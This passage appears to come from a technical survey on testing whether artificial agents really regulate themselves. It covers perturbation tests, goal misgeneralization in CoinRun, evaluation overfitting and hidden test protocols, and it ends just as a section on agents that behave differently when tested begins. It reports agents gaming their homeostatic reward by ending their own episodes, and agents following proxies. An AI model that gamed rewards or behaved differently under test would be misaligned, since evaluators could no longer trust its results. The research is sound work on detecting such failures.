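| Disturbance | Response A | Response B | Response C |
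|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | **1, 2, 3, 4** | 9, 10, 11, 12 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | **1, 2, 3, 4** | 9, 10, 11, 12 |
| 9, 10, 11, 12 | 9, 10, 11, 12 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | **1, 2, 3, 4** |

By choosing the outcomes in bold, the agent reduces 12 possible outcomes to four, the fewest it can achieve. Each response produces a given outcome for only one disturbance. With three responses, at most three disturbances can end in the same outcome, so 12 disturbances need at least 12 / 3 = 4 outcomes.

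The argument depends on one condition, that no outcome appears twice in the same column. In real worlds it often does, because something passive absorbs part of the disturbance. An animal's fat does this during a short famine. *The Law of Requisite Variety* allows for this buffering with an extra term:

$$V(E) \ge V(D) - V(R) - K$$

$V$ is variety, the logarithm of the number of possibilities. $E$ is the set of outcomes in the essential variables, $D$ the disturbances, $R$ the responses, and $K$ the variety that buffering removes. In the table $K$ is zero, so the limit in base-2 logarithms is $\log_2 12 - \log_2 3 = 2$, or four outcomes.

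An agent with a single response has $V(R) = \log 1 = 0$, so every difference between disturbances that the buffer does not absorb reaches the agent's essential variables. In the table, an agent that always gave response A would end in 12 different outcomes. If only outcome 1 were survivable, it would die in 11 of 12 cases.

If a fixed routine survives a varied suite, the buffering must be large. In the food world, surplus food and a reserve of 10 units buffer the blind tour. A researcher can reduce either until fixed routines fail, as long as the reference agent still survives.

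The law sets a limit but does not guarantee that an agent with many responses will choose the right ones. A random agent's actions have plenty of variety, but they do not depend on the disturbance, so they cancel none of it.

The law also suggests a check on the results. If a thermostat worked perfectly, nobody could tell from the room's temperature record what the weather had been. A researcher can likewise try to guess which perturbation an agent met from its energy record alone. If the guess is easy, the agent did not keep the perturbation from affecting its energy. The perturbation should, however, be easy to guess from the agent's actions, because a regulator has to act differently in different conditions. With the blind loop, the researcher can identify the change from the energy record but not from the actions.

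### Falsifying the energy reading

An agent that copes with a change to its world may not be responding to its own need. To test whether it is, a researcher can alter the energy reading it receives. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) uses agents whose networks receive internal state and external observations as separate inputs, which makes this change simple.

The researcher puts the agent in the same surroundings $o$ with a low reading and then with a high one, and compares the probabilities of its actions:

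$$\Delta(o) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_a \left| \pi(a \mid o, h_{\text{low}}) - \pi(a \mid o, h_{\text{high}}) \right|$$

$\Delta$ is 0 if the agent ignores the reading and 1 if the two readings never lead to the same action. When the forager stands on A and B is ripe, it walks towards B if the reading is 8 and stays put if the reading is 10, so $\Delta$ is 1. For both blind agents, $\Delta$ is always 0.

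The researcher can also clamp the reading, holding it at one value for a whole run. With the reading clamped at 10, the forager starves even though ripe food is no more than two steps away. Its death is evidence that it relies on the reading instead of following a fixed routine.

An agent that behaves differently when its energy reading changes may not be using the reading to manage its energy. In the robot experiments with the oscillators, the controller that deteriorated most was highly sensitive to a sensor it did not need. A copy trained with noise on that sensor learned to ignore it and performed well. The test should therefore check the direction of the change. A low reading should make the agent look for food sooner or accept more risk to get it. The false values should also lie in the range the agent normally meets, since a network can react strangely to any unfamiliar number.

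Agents with memory present the converse problem. An agent might ignore its energy reading and count the steps since its last meal. Clamping the reading would not change its behavior, even though it roughly tracks its need for food. Giving it an unexpected meal while holding the reading constant would reveal the counting, because the agent should then delay its next search for food.

### Disturbing the senses, the actions and the world

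*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides a useful catalogue of disturbances. Its toolkit has more than 60 tasks, mostly with simulated robots, and can falsify what the agent observes, including its reward, alter the action it chose, or change the environment. The disturbances can be random noise or attacks chosen by an adversary. They can also be shifts in the robot's own dynamics, such as a longer torso, or outside events, such as wind or a second robot arm that gets in the way. Researchers can apply them at every step, at intervals or once per episode, during training or only afterwards.

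In tests on a simulated runner, noise in the observations or actions quickly lowered the scores of standard learning algorithms, especially if the agents had not trained with it. False observations chosen by a language model did more damage to a four-legged robot's performance than uniform noise did, and an attack every 100 steps did more than one every 500. One algorithm designed for safety scored higher with disturbances than without them, so a disturbance does not always make a task harder.

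The toolkit measures how much reward an agent keeps, so a blind agent would pass all of its observation tests. Disturbing the agent's actions or body is more useful against fixed routines. In the food world, one wrong step permanently shifts the blind loop off its plant. Raising the energy drain from 1 to 1.25 units per step kills the blind loop at step 24, while the forager and the tour survive.

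### Why added randomness is not enough

Researchers once relied heavily on random disturbances to catch agents that had memorised a game. They had good reason, because Brute, a method that searches for good sequences of actions without looking at the screen, had beaten the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games. A common remedy was "sticky actions", in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. One repeated action can ruin a memorised sequence, so Brute's scores fell.

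Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such randomness also exposes agents that use their observations. Their agents collected good objects and avoided bad ones in mazes where the highest possible score was 2.1. After training on ten mazes, the best agents with image-processing networks scored 2.1 on those mazes and about −0.1 on new ones. After training on 10,000 mazes, they scored 2.1 on both.

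In some training mazes, Zhang and colleagues also reversed the value of each object at random. When the probability of reversal was one half, agents could learn no general rule about which objects were good, but those with few training mazes still scored close to the maximum by memorising the mazes.

Zhang and colleagues then returned the overfitted agents to their training mazes and added sticky actions, random starting positions or both. The scores stayed high. A repeated action moves the agent only slightly, and because its network responds to what it sees, it can continue from the new position. The agents were closed-loop, but tests on new mazes showed that they still depended on the particular mazes they had trained on. Zhang and colleagues recommended separate training and test sets even for games that already contain randomness.

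The experiments are old and used small networks, but their results match the arithmetic for the food world. Randomness in the agent's steps breaks a routine that depends on an exact sequence of actions. If the routine depends on where objects are, the researcher has to move them.

### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the levels varied but the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agents learned to play well. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents usually ran past it to the end of the level. They had learned a proxy, moving right, that earned the full reward as long as the coin stayed at the right-hand end.

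The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, so a test of general competence would not have revealed the problem. A survival agent could fail the same way if it learned to walk to a corner where food had always grown.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so its raw success rate should be compared with that of a null agent. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often their agents would have touched an invisible coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, instead ran an agent that chose at random among three ways of moving right. It got the coin in 55.50 per cent of levels, and a normally trained agent got it in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 levels. Without the null agent, 59 per cent might have looked like partial success. Armstrong and colleagues thought the small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and lava, and they watched the trained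 agent jump against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Another agent, trained further in levels with moved coins, reached 71.70 per cent, so a better policy was possible in the test levels.

Small changes in training were enough to weaken the proxy in the coin task. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, and the agent then coped with coins anywhere. The maze task needed a larger change. Agents trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept heading there until the area in which the cheese could appear in training was quite large.

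Langosco and colleagues also changed which resource was scarce. Their agents collected keys to open chests, and only the chests brought reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests. In a survival world, making a scarce resource plentiful could similarly reveal an agent that gathers the resource whether or not it needs more.

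The designer of these tests already suspected what the proxy was. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies how to find worlds that expose a proxy without knowing it in advance. It calls a level "distinguishing" if pursuing the proxy there can lose the agent reward. Such levels may be too rare in ordinary training to affect what the agent learns. In two of the paper's three grid worlds, agents kept pursuing the proxy until about 10 per cent of the training levels were distinguishing. In the third, they stopped at about 1 per cent.

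Their method searches for levels in which the agent has high regret, meaning that it scores far below what is possible. In the notation used for survival metrics, it looks for a world $W'$ with a large gap

$$J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, W') - J(\pi, W')$$

between the reference agent and the agent under test. Searching for low scores alone would favour worlds in which nobody can do well, and some of the levels in these experiments were indeed unsolvable. When a program computed the best possible score for every level, the strongest version of the search prevented the failure even where only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. When the search had to estimate the best score from the agent's own past results, it went wrong in the game with keys and chests, because the agent had rarely done well in the revealing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the search for training, but it could also help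 a researcher choose perturbations, and the same result is a reason to build the reference agent independently of the agent under test.

### Damaging Lenia patterns and cellular automata

The remaining target for perturbation is the agent's body. Lenia is a continuous relative of the Game of Life in which cells take any value between 0 and 1, and some of its patterns move while keeping their shape. In *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) tested four such patterns by blocking out regions of the grid, so that nearby cells had to update without information from those regions. They ran each pattern for 2,000 steps in ten environments, from 360 starting directions.

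Cool and colleagues sorted the results into three categories. A pattern is dead if its total mass falls below 0.01. It has recovered if its average distance from its typical form, over five steps, returns to the range of its natural variation. Otherwise it has not recovered. This last category includes patterns that grow without limit or turn into something else, which a score based on mass alone would count as survivors. For the patterns that recovered, they also recorded how long recovery took, how distorted the patterns became and how far they turned.

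Three of the patterns tended to turn away from blocked regions or slide along their edges, though nobody had designed or selected them to do so. The fourth usually died on contact. To find out why, the researchers placed a small blocked square on every active part of each pattern in turn. The Orbium died if the square was at the centre of its leading edge but turned away if the square was slightly further forward or to one side. Another pattern survived at every position. Large turns happened only after long, distorted recoveries, when the square was close to positions that were fatal or from which the pattern could not recover. An average over all positions would have hidden this, so a suite should vary the location of the damage as well as the amount. The results cover four patterns and one kind of disturbance at one scale.

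*Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (2024) used machine learning to look for patterns that stay intact when they meet obstacles. Because the search selects for this ability, an unfamiliar kind of damage would be a stronger test of these patterns than another obstacle.

The same caution applies to neural cellular automata, grids in which every cell updates itself with the same small neural network. In *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance*, Masumori, Sato and Ikegami (2026) trained eight of them to grow a picture of a lizard and regrow circular patches erased from it. They then damaged the finished lizard in the same way and measured recovery both from the visible colours in the damaged area and from the full state of the cells, most of which is hidden. The two measures can differ because the picture may look right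 before the cells have settled.

Even in an undamaged lizard, the hidden values constantly fluctuate by small amounts. Masumori and colleagues also suppressed these fluctuations during repair, outside a wide area around the wound, and the lizard recovered significantly less well. The fluctuations therefore contribute to the repair, which the researchers could not have learned by observing an undisturbed lizard.

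Some automata tolerate damage even though they were trained without it. *Mixtures of Neural Cellular Automata* (2025) tested three kinds of damage on such automata. Deleting a square patch did less harm than adding noise to the whole image. Automata that could switch between several update rules recovered much better than those with only one. This fits the law of requisite variety, though the experiment did not test it.

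Varying the amount of damage shows where recovery begins to fail. In *MetaLearnNCA* (2026), a grid of cells stores what the system has learned about a classification task. The system classified 98.0 per cent of test images correctly with an intact grid, 93.4 per cent after noise had replaced one circular patch, and 81.8 per cent after two. Each patch covered about 6.4 per cent of the grid, but the second reduced accuracy by more than twice as much as the first and made the results vary much more between runs. Testing only one patch would therefore have overestimated how well the system tolerates damage. *Texture Regenerating and Grafting Using Genome-Driven Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) likewise found that repair became less reliable as the damaged area grew.

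The amount of damage can mislead unless its arrangement is also reported. In *Conditional Morphogenesis* (2025), automata that had grown handwritten digits lost half of their active pixels at random and recovered almost perfectly within 48 steps. Scattered losses leave most cells with intact neighbours to copy from, which a solid hole of the same size would not, so losing half the pixels this way is not necessarily more severe than losing a few patches.

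*A New Kind of Network?* (2026) removes cells and also randomly alters the signal that determines which picture the automaton should grow. An automaton that repairs holes perfectly could still fail the second test, much as the forager in the food world can cope with missing plants but not with a false energy reading.

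## Keeping the test worlds hidden

A perturbation suite stops exposing fixed routines once designers know what is in it. In the small food world with plants at A, B and C, an agent following the blind tour starves when two of the plants move. A designer who knows where the plants will go can add those cells to the route, and the agent may then pass without sensing anything. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because anyone who keeps adjusting an agent until it passes a known set of tests is likely to end up with one fitted to those tests.

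### What an unseen world can rule out

Researchers who say they tested an agent on unseen worlds may mean new seeds, held-out worlds or a hidden test distribution. A seed is the number that starts a simulator's random number generator. In some simulators it sets only chance events in a fixed world, such as where the agent starts, and in others it determines the whole map. Held-out worlds change something that stayed the same throughout training. With a hidden test distribution, the designer does not know what will change either.

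| Test on | Catches reliance on | Can miss reliance on |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds in one fixed world | One exact sequence of events | The layout of that world |
| New seeds for a program that builds worlds | One layout | Anything that all the program's worlds share |
| Held-out worlds | A feature that never varied in training | The designer's knowledge of the test worlds |
| Worlds from a hidden distribution | The designer's knowledge of the test worlds | Luck, or hints from earlier test results |

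Many tests of foraging agents use new seeds. *ForagerSim* (2026) compares learning algorithms with a hand-built navigation system and a human player in eight kinds of world. The player practised a few episodes of each kind and then played on unseen seeds. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026) presents ForageWorld, where a program builds the arenas and agents must explore, remember food patches and survive.

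New seeds of this kind expose an agent that has memorised its maps, as Zhang and colleagues' maze agents had. They would not have exposed the CoinRun agents that ignored the coin, because the coin was in the same position in every level.

In WorldTest, an agent first explores a world without reward and then faces versions of it with altered dynamics and explicit goals, according to PPC Land's *MIT researchers expose major gaps in AI world understanding*. An agent that has only memorised the original world should struggle, unless its designer has studied the altered versions.

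### Generalized environments

*Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) treats an evaluation as an interaction between a designer, who builds an agent, and an evaluator, who scores it. The paper assumes that the designer wants only the highest score. Few researchers care only about the score, but an evaluation method that withstands such a designer also frees honest ones from worrying about their own biases.

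Evaluation overfitting happens when an algorithm does well in the evaluation but not in the target distribution, the range of conditions that the evaluation was meant to represent. Whiteson and colleagues distinguish three forms that matter here:

- **Data overfitting:** a policy suits the data it learned from but not new data from the same environment. Fresh seeds prevent this.
- **Environment overfitting:** the learning algorithm itself suits one environment and does badly in others for which it was intended. Testing in several environments prevents this.
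- **Uncertainty overfitting:** the agent suits a published distribution of environments that only approximates the real target. Hiding the distribution prevents this.

They considered environment overfitting the greater danger in reinforcement learning, because a designer with a simulator can practise without limit. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, a designer can work out the best policy beforehand and submit an agent that follows it, and that agent will outscore every agent that has to learn.

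Their remedy is to replace the single test environment with a generalized environment, which is a set of worlds $\Theta$ together with a distribution $\mu$ that gives the probability of each:

$$G = \langle \Theta, \mu \rangle$$

The evaluator draws a new world for each trial and summarises the scores. If the summary is an average, then in the notation used for survival metrics the expected score of policy $\pi$ is

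$$\bar{J}(\pi, G) = \sum_{\theta \in \Theta} \mu(\theta)\, J(\pi, \theta)$$

For example, let $\Theta$ contain twelve versions of the food world, with regrowth times from 1 to 12 steps, all equally likely. An agent scores 1 in a world where it can live indefinitely and 0 elsewhere. The blind loop needs its plant to regrow within 4 steps, so it averages 4/12, or 33 per cent. The blind tour survives in every version and averages 100 per cent. If the evaluator adds a copy of each version in which the plants at A and B have moved away, the tour's average falls to 50 per cent and the loop's to 17 per cent. A generalized environment therefore exposes an agent's reliance on a feature only if that feature varies among the environment's worlds.

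#### Open, secret and meta-generalized methods

In the open method, the designer knows $G$ and can draw as many practice worlds from it as they like. The evaluator then tests the agent on new draws. Because the designer cannot know which worlds will come up, it doesn't help to tune the agent to any one world, but it does help to tune it to $G$ as a whole. This is harmless if $G$ really is the target, but it becomes uncertainty overfitting if $G$ is only an estimate. Whiteson and colleagues give the example of a helicopter that has to hover in wind, when the evaluator has only limited information about typical winds.

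In the secret method, the evaluator hides $G$ and gives the designer a fixed set of tuning worlds. The agent has to cope with the distributions that could have produced those worlds. The evaluator doesn't need to write $G$ down, as long as there is a way to produce more worlds of the same kind.

The meta-generalized method avoids the need for secrecy by adding a second level of sampling. The evaluator publishes a distribution over generalized environments, $H = \langle \Gamma, \tau \rangle$. For each round of testing, the evaluator draws a new $G_i$ from $\Gamma$ according to $\tau$, then tests the agent in a series of worlds from that $G_i$. In the food world, plants might mostly regrow fast in one round and mostly slowly in another. An agent can learn during a round which kind of round it is in, so the two levels cannot be merged into one distribution. The method requires many trials, since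 a hundred rounds of a hundred worlds each would take 10,000 trials per agent.

#### Fitting and overfitting

Designers may often want specialisation, so Whiteson and colleagues distinguish fitting from overfitting. Fitting means customising an algorithm to the target distribution even though it then performs worse in worlds outside it, which they regard as always desirable. An algorithm is overfitted when it is customised to the evaluation and performs worse on the target distribution as a result, which they regard as always undesirable.

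Whether a policy is overfit depends on the claim it is used to support. PolyWorld's joggers were well suited to a borderless world full of food, but they would be overfit if their long survival were used as evidence for a claim about foraging in general. This is a reason to state the claim before the test, because a designer who states it afterwards can always narrow it until the agent fits.

An agent has little need to learn if its target contains only one world. If the designer knows that world, a planning program can compute the best policy in advance. A test of whether an agent adjusts to its circumstances therefore needs a target with several worlds, and the agent must start without information about which one it is in.

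#### The tile-coding experiment

Whiteson and colleagues used tile coding to show that their method could detect a useful ability that a single-world test would miss. Tile coding divides the range of each quantity an agent observes into tiles and learns a value for each tile. The designer normally has to know the range beforehand. If the assumed range is far too wide, most of the tiles cover values that never occur, leaving few to distinguish the values that do. The researchers built an adaptive version that spreads its tiles over the range observed so far and stretches them when a new value falls outside it.

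The researchers turned Mountain Car and two other standard tasks into generalized environments. Each new world scaled, shifted, inverted or otherwise transformed the agent's observations, and varied the noise and starting conditions. They compared the adaptive agents with a baseline that used one observation range wide enough for every world, and with a "cheater" that received the correct range for each world. For each type of agent, they tried 3,024 settings on 25 tuning worlds and ran the best on 100 new ones.

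The adaptive agents did significantly better than the baseline in all three tasks and roughly matched the cheater. In an ordinary one-world test, the designer would have found the right range by trial and error, and the adaptation would have looked useless. Whiteson and colleagues say that they chose the distribution to favour the adaptive method. The experiment is good evidence that a generalized test can reveal an ability, but it does not measure how often one-world tests mislead in practice.

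Whiteson and colleagues also warn against averaging scores across very different worlds. Suppose agent X lives 10,000 steps in a rich world and 20 steps in each of two harsh ones, while agent Y lives 9,000, 100 and 100. X has the higher average, 3,347 against 3,067, but Y lives longer in two of the three worlds. An alternative is to estimate the probability that one agent outscores the other in a randomly chosen world. When Whiteson and colleagues pooled their three tasks, the adaptive agent with the best average did significantly worse on this measure than another adaptive agent.

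#### Why secrecy suits contests

The secret method needs a neutral third party, because a designer who runs the test learns what is in it. This is manageable in a contest, where one group keeps the worlds secret for a few weeks or months and tests all the agents at about the same time. To compare an agent from this year with one from five years later, the group would have to keep the worlds secret for all five years. Whiteson and colleagues thought this was probably infeasible, so they recommended the open method for measuring progress over time and the secret method for competitions.

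### EVAAA's held-out tests

*EVAAA* separates its test worlds from its training worlds but publishes both. The agents' reward depends only on their four essential variables, and an episode ends if any of these leaves its range.

Training has four levels. At level 1, agents forage in open fields. Level 2 adds obstacles such as bonfires and rocks, with landmarks that show where resources are. Level 3 has partial walls, and in one version, 3-2, all the food in an episode lies in a single region chosen at random. Level 4 adds a patrolling predator and a day-night cycle that changes visibility and temperature.

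The seven testbeds are absent from training, and each isolates an ability:

| Testbed | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Two-resource choice | Going for the resource that the agent needs more |
| Collision avoidance | Reaching a resource without hitting obstacles |
| Risk-taking | Accepting danger when a need is pressing |
| Y-maze | Finding resources in a branching space |
| Goal manipulation | Changing plans when an internal variable suddenly shifts |
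| Multi-goal planning | Meeting several needs in a sensible order |
| Predator with day and night | Surviving threats that change with the time |

The goal-manipulation test most closely resembles the perturbations that distinguish regulation from routine, since it changes the agent's condition and checks whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Depending on the testbed, an agent succeeds by getting a resource within a limited number of steps or by surviving to the end.

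The researchers trained three algorithms. DQN learns a value for each action and picks the best, PPO adjusts its policy directly, and DreamerV3 learns a model of the world with a memory. DreamerV3 survived longest at every training level, while DQN and PPO coped only with the easiest version of level 1. Eight people played the same training and test tasks. Their success rates were close to 100 per cent on every testbed, far above those of any algorithm. Eight is a small sample, and people bring a lifetime of experience to a three-dimensional world, but they serve as a reference agent by showing that the tests can be passed.

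Training on harder levels did not steadily improve the test results. DreamerV3 did best of the algorithms on the testbeds, but agents trained on a harder level sometimes did no better than those trained on an easier one, or did worse, even on tasks as basic as choosing between two resources. This may be because a harder level has its own regularities, which an agent can learn instead of a more general skill.

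The Y-maze exposed a habit of this kind. Some agents that had trained in version 3-2 ended their own episodes when they could not find food. In training, death led to a fresh start, perhaps with the food in an easier place. Death also stops further losses. One form of the reward in *EVAAA* is the negative of the distance from the set points, so an agent loses reward on each step with an unmet need. A starving agent that loses 0.5 per step and has 200 steps left to live can expect to lose 100, but at most 10 if it can die within 20 steps.

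This is proxy gaming of the homeostatic reward. The agent responds to its own condition, but in the wrong direction, and is as bad at self-maintenance as an agent can be. Training scores alone would not reliably reveal this, because an agent that searches hard and starves also has short episodes. Researchers saw the habit when they watched agents in an unfamiliar setting with no food in reach.

The code of *EVAAA* is public, so anyone can see its seven testbeds, even though they are held out from training. This matters little for the original results, since the researchers used standard algorithms and had no stake in a high score. It matters more when a later designer tries to beat those results, because that designer can practise on the testbeds, or train many agents and keep whichever happens to do best there.

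### How reported scores wear secrecy out

Scores give the designer some information about the hidden worlds, even if nobody ever sees them. A designer who makes a small change, resubmits the agent and sees the score rise will keep the change, and some of those rises will be due to quirks of the particular worlds in the test.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, measured how much reusing a holdout set can inflate a classifier's score. They generated 20,000 data points, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, and put half in a training set and half in a holdout set. The attributes had nothing to do with the labels, so no classifier could be right more than 50 per cent of the time on new data. A simulated analyst found attributes that correlated with the label in the training set, then kept those that also correlated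 strongly enough, and with the same sign, in the holdout set. It combined the 500 strongest into a classifier, which scored over 63 per cent on the holdout set but did no better than guessing on fresh data.

The analyst had used the holdout set only to check one attribute at a time. Some attributes passed because they matched the holdout set by chance, and 500 of them combined looked like a real ability. A designer could get the same false result with 500 small habits, such as turning left at dead ends, by keeping those that raised the score on the hidden test worlds.

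#### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues limit the damage by controlling what the holdout set gives away. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, would work as follows with survival tests:

1. The evaluator computes the share of tuning worlds and the share of hidden worlds in which the agent survives.
2. If the two shares differ by less than a threshold, to which the evaluator adds a little random noise, the designer gets back the tuning score.
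3. If they differ by more, the designer gets the hidden score with noise added, and the evaluator deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the evaluator stops answering.

With a threshold of 4 percentage points, if an agent survives in 82 per cent of tuning worlds and 80 per cent of hidden ones, the designer would normally receive the answer 82 per cent and learn only that the two scores are close. If the agent survives in 82 per cent of tuning worlds but only 61 per cent of hidden ones, the designer would receive an answer near 61 per cent. This answer reveals much more about the hidden worlds, so it uses up budget.

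The number of hidden worlds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, but roughly with the square root of the budget. Overfitted agents therefore use up the test, while checking real progress takes few extra worlds. In the random-label experiment, Thresholdout kept the classifier from overfitting to the holdout set, with less noise than the proof requires. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows only as the square of the size of the holdout set.

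The proof applies to survival tests only if the hidden worlds are independent draws from one distribution. The method also works best when the tuning worlds resemble the hidden ones. If the hidden worlds are of a different kind, most agents will score differently on the two sets, which will soon use up the budget. Storing 10,000 labelled data points is easy, but running an agent for a lifetime in 10,000 worlds may take a lot of computation.

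#### Yes-or-no answers

An evaluator can also reveal only whether an agent passed. Dwork and colleagues analyse this in an algorithm called SparseValidate, which stops after a set number $B$ of positive answers. Suppose that any agent without the ability, if chosen in advance, has a probability of at most $\beta$ of passing by luck. If the designer adapts each submission to the earlier answers, the probability that submission $i$ passes by luck is at most

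$$\beta \sum_{j=0}^{\min(i-1,\,B)} \binom{i}{j}$$

The sum limits how many different histories of answers the designer could have seen. With $\beta$ at one in a million and $B = 1$, the limit for the hundredth submission is 101 in a million, or about 0.01 per cent. With $B = 3$ it is about 17 per cent. The designer learns little from failures, which are expected, but each reported pass multiplies the number of possible histories. These limits are for the worst case, and a real designer will usually learn much less from the answers.

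#### Leaderboards

Contests usually publish a ranking while entries are still coming in. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, limits how often people can submit and splits its test data in two. One part produces the public leaderboard during the contest, and the other decides the final ranking. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, point out that this protects the final ranking but leaves the public leaderboard open to overfitting.

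The Ladder mechanism publishes a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and rounds it to the nearest multiple of that margin. With a margin of 0.05 and a previous best of 0.60, an agent that scores 0.63 sees 0.60 again, and one that scores 0.66 sees 0.65. This hides small lucky gains. If $n$ is the size of the test set and $k$ the number of submissions, the error in the published best score stays within a constant times $(\log k / n)^{1/3}$. Under Kaggle's method, the error can grow with $\sqrt{k}$.

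Blum and Hardt also ran the Ladder on the submissions to a real Kaggle contest. It ranked them nearly the same as Kaggle's own method did, and there had been little overfitting to prevent. Ordinary contestants may therefore cause far less overfitting than an adversary could. But an evolutionary search that submits thousands of candidates behaves more like the adversary than like a person who submits a few entries a day.

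Contestants with several accounts weaken the mechanism. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An evaluator should therefore count submissions per research group.

### Selection through an imperfect test

Even a test that leaks no information about its worlds will pass some trivial survival loops, and a large search will find them. If a suite catches 99 per cent of these loops, 100 out of 10,000 looping candidates will pass.

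How much a pass means then depends on how common real regulation was among the candidates. Let $p$ be the share of candidates that regulate themselves, $s$ the share of those that pass, and $f$ the share of loops that pass. The probability that an agent which passed really regulates itself is

$$P(\text{regulates} \mid \text{passes}) = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

Suppose that 10 regulating agents compete alongside the 10,000 loops, and that 9 of them pass. The suite rejects 99 per cent of the loops, so 100 loops pass as well. Only about 8 per cent of the 109 passing agents regulate anything, and a researcher who picks one at random will probably pick a loop.

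A further suite with the same error rates would leave about 1 loop and 8 regulating agents, but only if its errors are independent of the earlier ones, which they may not be. If the 100 loops passed because they are all tours that survive any regrowth time, another suite that varies regrowth times will pass all 100 again. The follow-up therefore has to vary other features of the world.

Breeding from the agents that pass makes the problem worse. If 100 loops and 9 regulating agents each leave the same number of offspring, most of the next generation will inherit whatever trick let their parents pass. A suite that caught 99 per cent of loops in the original population may catch hardly any of the loops descended from those it missed. Something similar happened in Pong, where a new rule led only to a new exploit. Researchers should therefore use a hidden suite only to test the agents a search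 produces. If they want evolution to favour robust agents, they can use varied training worlds during the search and keep the hidden ones for afterwards.

### A workable protocol

A protocol must specify who holds the test worlds, what the designer learns, when the worlds are retired, and what both sides commit to beforehand. The following arrangement combines the secret method with the limits on feedback.

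1. **An independent group holds the tests.** It writes the program that generates the worlds and draws three separate batches: tuning worlds for the designer, feedback worlds for use during development, and final worlds for use once. It runs null agents and a reference agent in all of them, and discards worlds in which nothing can survive.
2. **Both sides register their commitments.** The designer states the essential variables, the range of conditions that the claim covers, the number of agents to submit and how many candidates the search will go through. The evaluator fixes the passing mark and the scoring rule. It also publishes a cryptographic hash of the generator and the worlds, a short code that would no longer match if anyone later altered the files.
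3. **The designer hands over a frozen agent.** The evaluator runs it on its own machines without a network connection. If the agent ran on the designer's computer, its sensor records would reveal the worlds.
4. **Feedback is scarce.** During development, the evaluator gives either a pass or fail or a score through the Ladder, and no results for individual worlds.
5. **The final batch decides.** The designer names one agent, and the evaluator tests it once and publishes the result alongside those of the null agents and the number of earlier submissions.
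6. **Used worlds retire.** The final worlds become public after the test. The feedback worlds retire when their budget is spent, or earlier if agents start to do clearly better on them than on fresh worlds from the same generator.

Registering the agents in advance reduces the number of worlds needed. For $k$ agents fixed beforehand and $n$ independent worlds, Blum and Hardt give a standard limit on the probability that any score between 0 and 1 is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$:

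$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

Keeping all errors within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence requires 738 test worlds for one agent and 1,659 for a hundred agents. These numbers no longer apply if the designer chooses each agent after seeing the previous one's score.

Withholding detailed results has a drawback, because researchers learn most from knowing where an agent failed. The Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 contest for agents that look for food, published its results by category. In a category about recognising that a larger reward will come later, the best score was 16 out of 30 and the top ten teams averaged 34 per cent. Researchers across the field can use such a breakdown to see which abilities agents lack. While a contest is still running, designers can also use it to see what to patch, so it is better to release it once the worlds are no longer used for testing.

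Secrecy can also hide flaws in the tests, because outsiders can't point out that a world is broken or unfair until they see it. Publishing retired worlds lets outsiders check them, and the hash lets them confirm that these were the worlds used, but by then the result has already influenced people. If a flaw is serious, the evaluator can rerun the stored agent on a new batch of worlds.

Stored agents also partly solve the problem of comparing agents over time. The evaluator can run the old agent and the new one together on worlds that neither designer has seen, instead of keeping one batch secret for five years. But designers learn more about the generator from every retired batch. Once they have seen several hundred worlds in which plants always take between 3 and 9 steps to regrow, they effectively know the distribution, and the secret method has become the open one. The evaluator then has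 to change the generator, for example by adding a kind of disturbance that no earlier batch contained.

If a small laboratory has no independent group to hold the test worlds, a colleague who does not work on the agents can hold them. This is weaker but still prevents most accidental tuning. A researcher who works alone can write the generator before building any agent and take the final seeds from a public lottery drawn after the agent is frozen. This hides the particular worlds but not their distribution, so the result supports the same claims as the open method. None of these arrangements helps if an agent can recognise that it is in a test world and behave differently there.

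## Agents that behave differently when tested

Even when the test worlds are hidden from the designer, the agent senses them during the test. If what it senses there differs from what it senses in ordinary life, its behaviour can differ too, and a good test result is then poor evidence of how it normally behaves. The best-known case comes from Avida, a system of self-copying programs.

### Ofria's filter for faster mutants

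An Avida organism is a string of commands. The system feeds numbers to the organisms and speeds up the reproduction of those that process the numbers in useful ways, such as by adding two together (Discover, 2005). Charles Ofria, who directed the Digital Evolution Laboratory at Michigan State University, wanted to study a different advantage, robustness to mutation. When mutations are frequent, many of an organism's copies don't work, so a fast organism that makes ten copies, three of which work, will lose to a slower one that makes six, five of which work.

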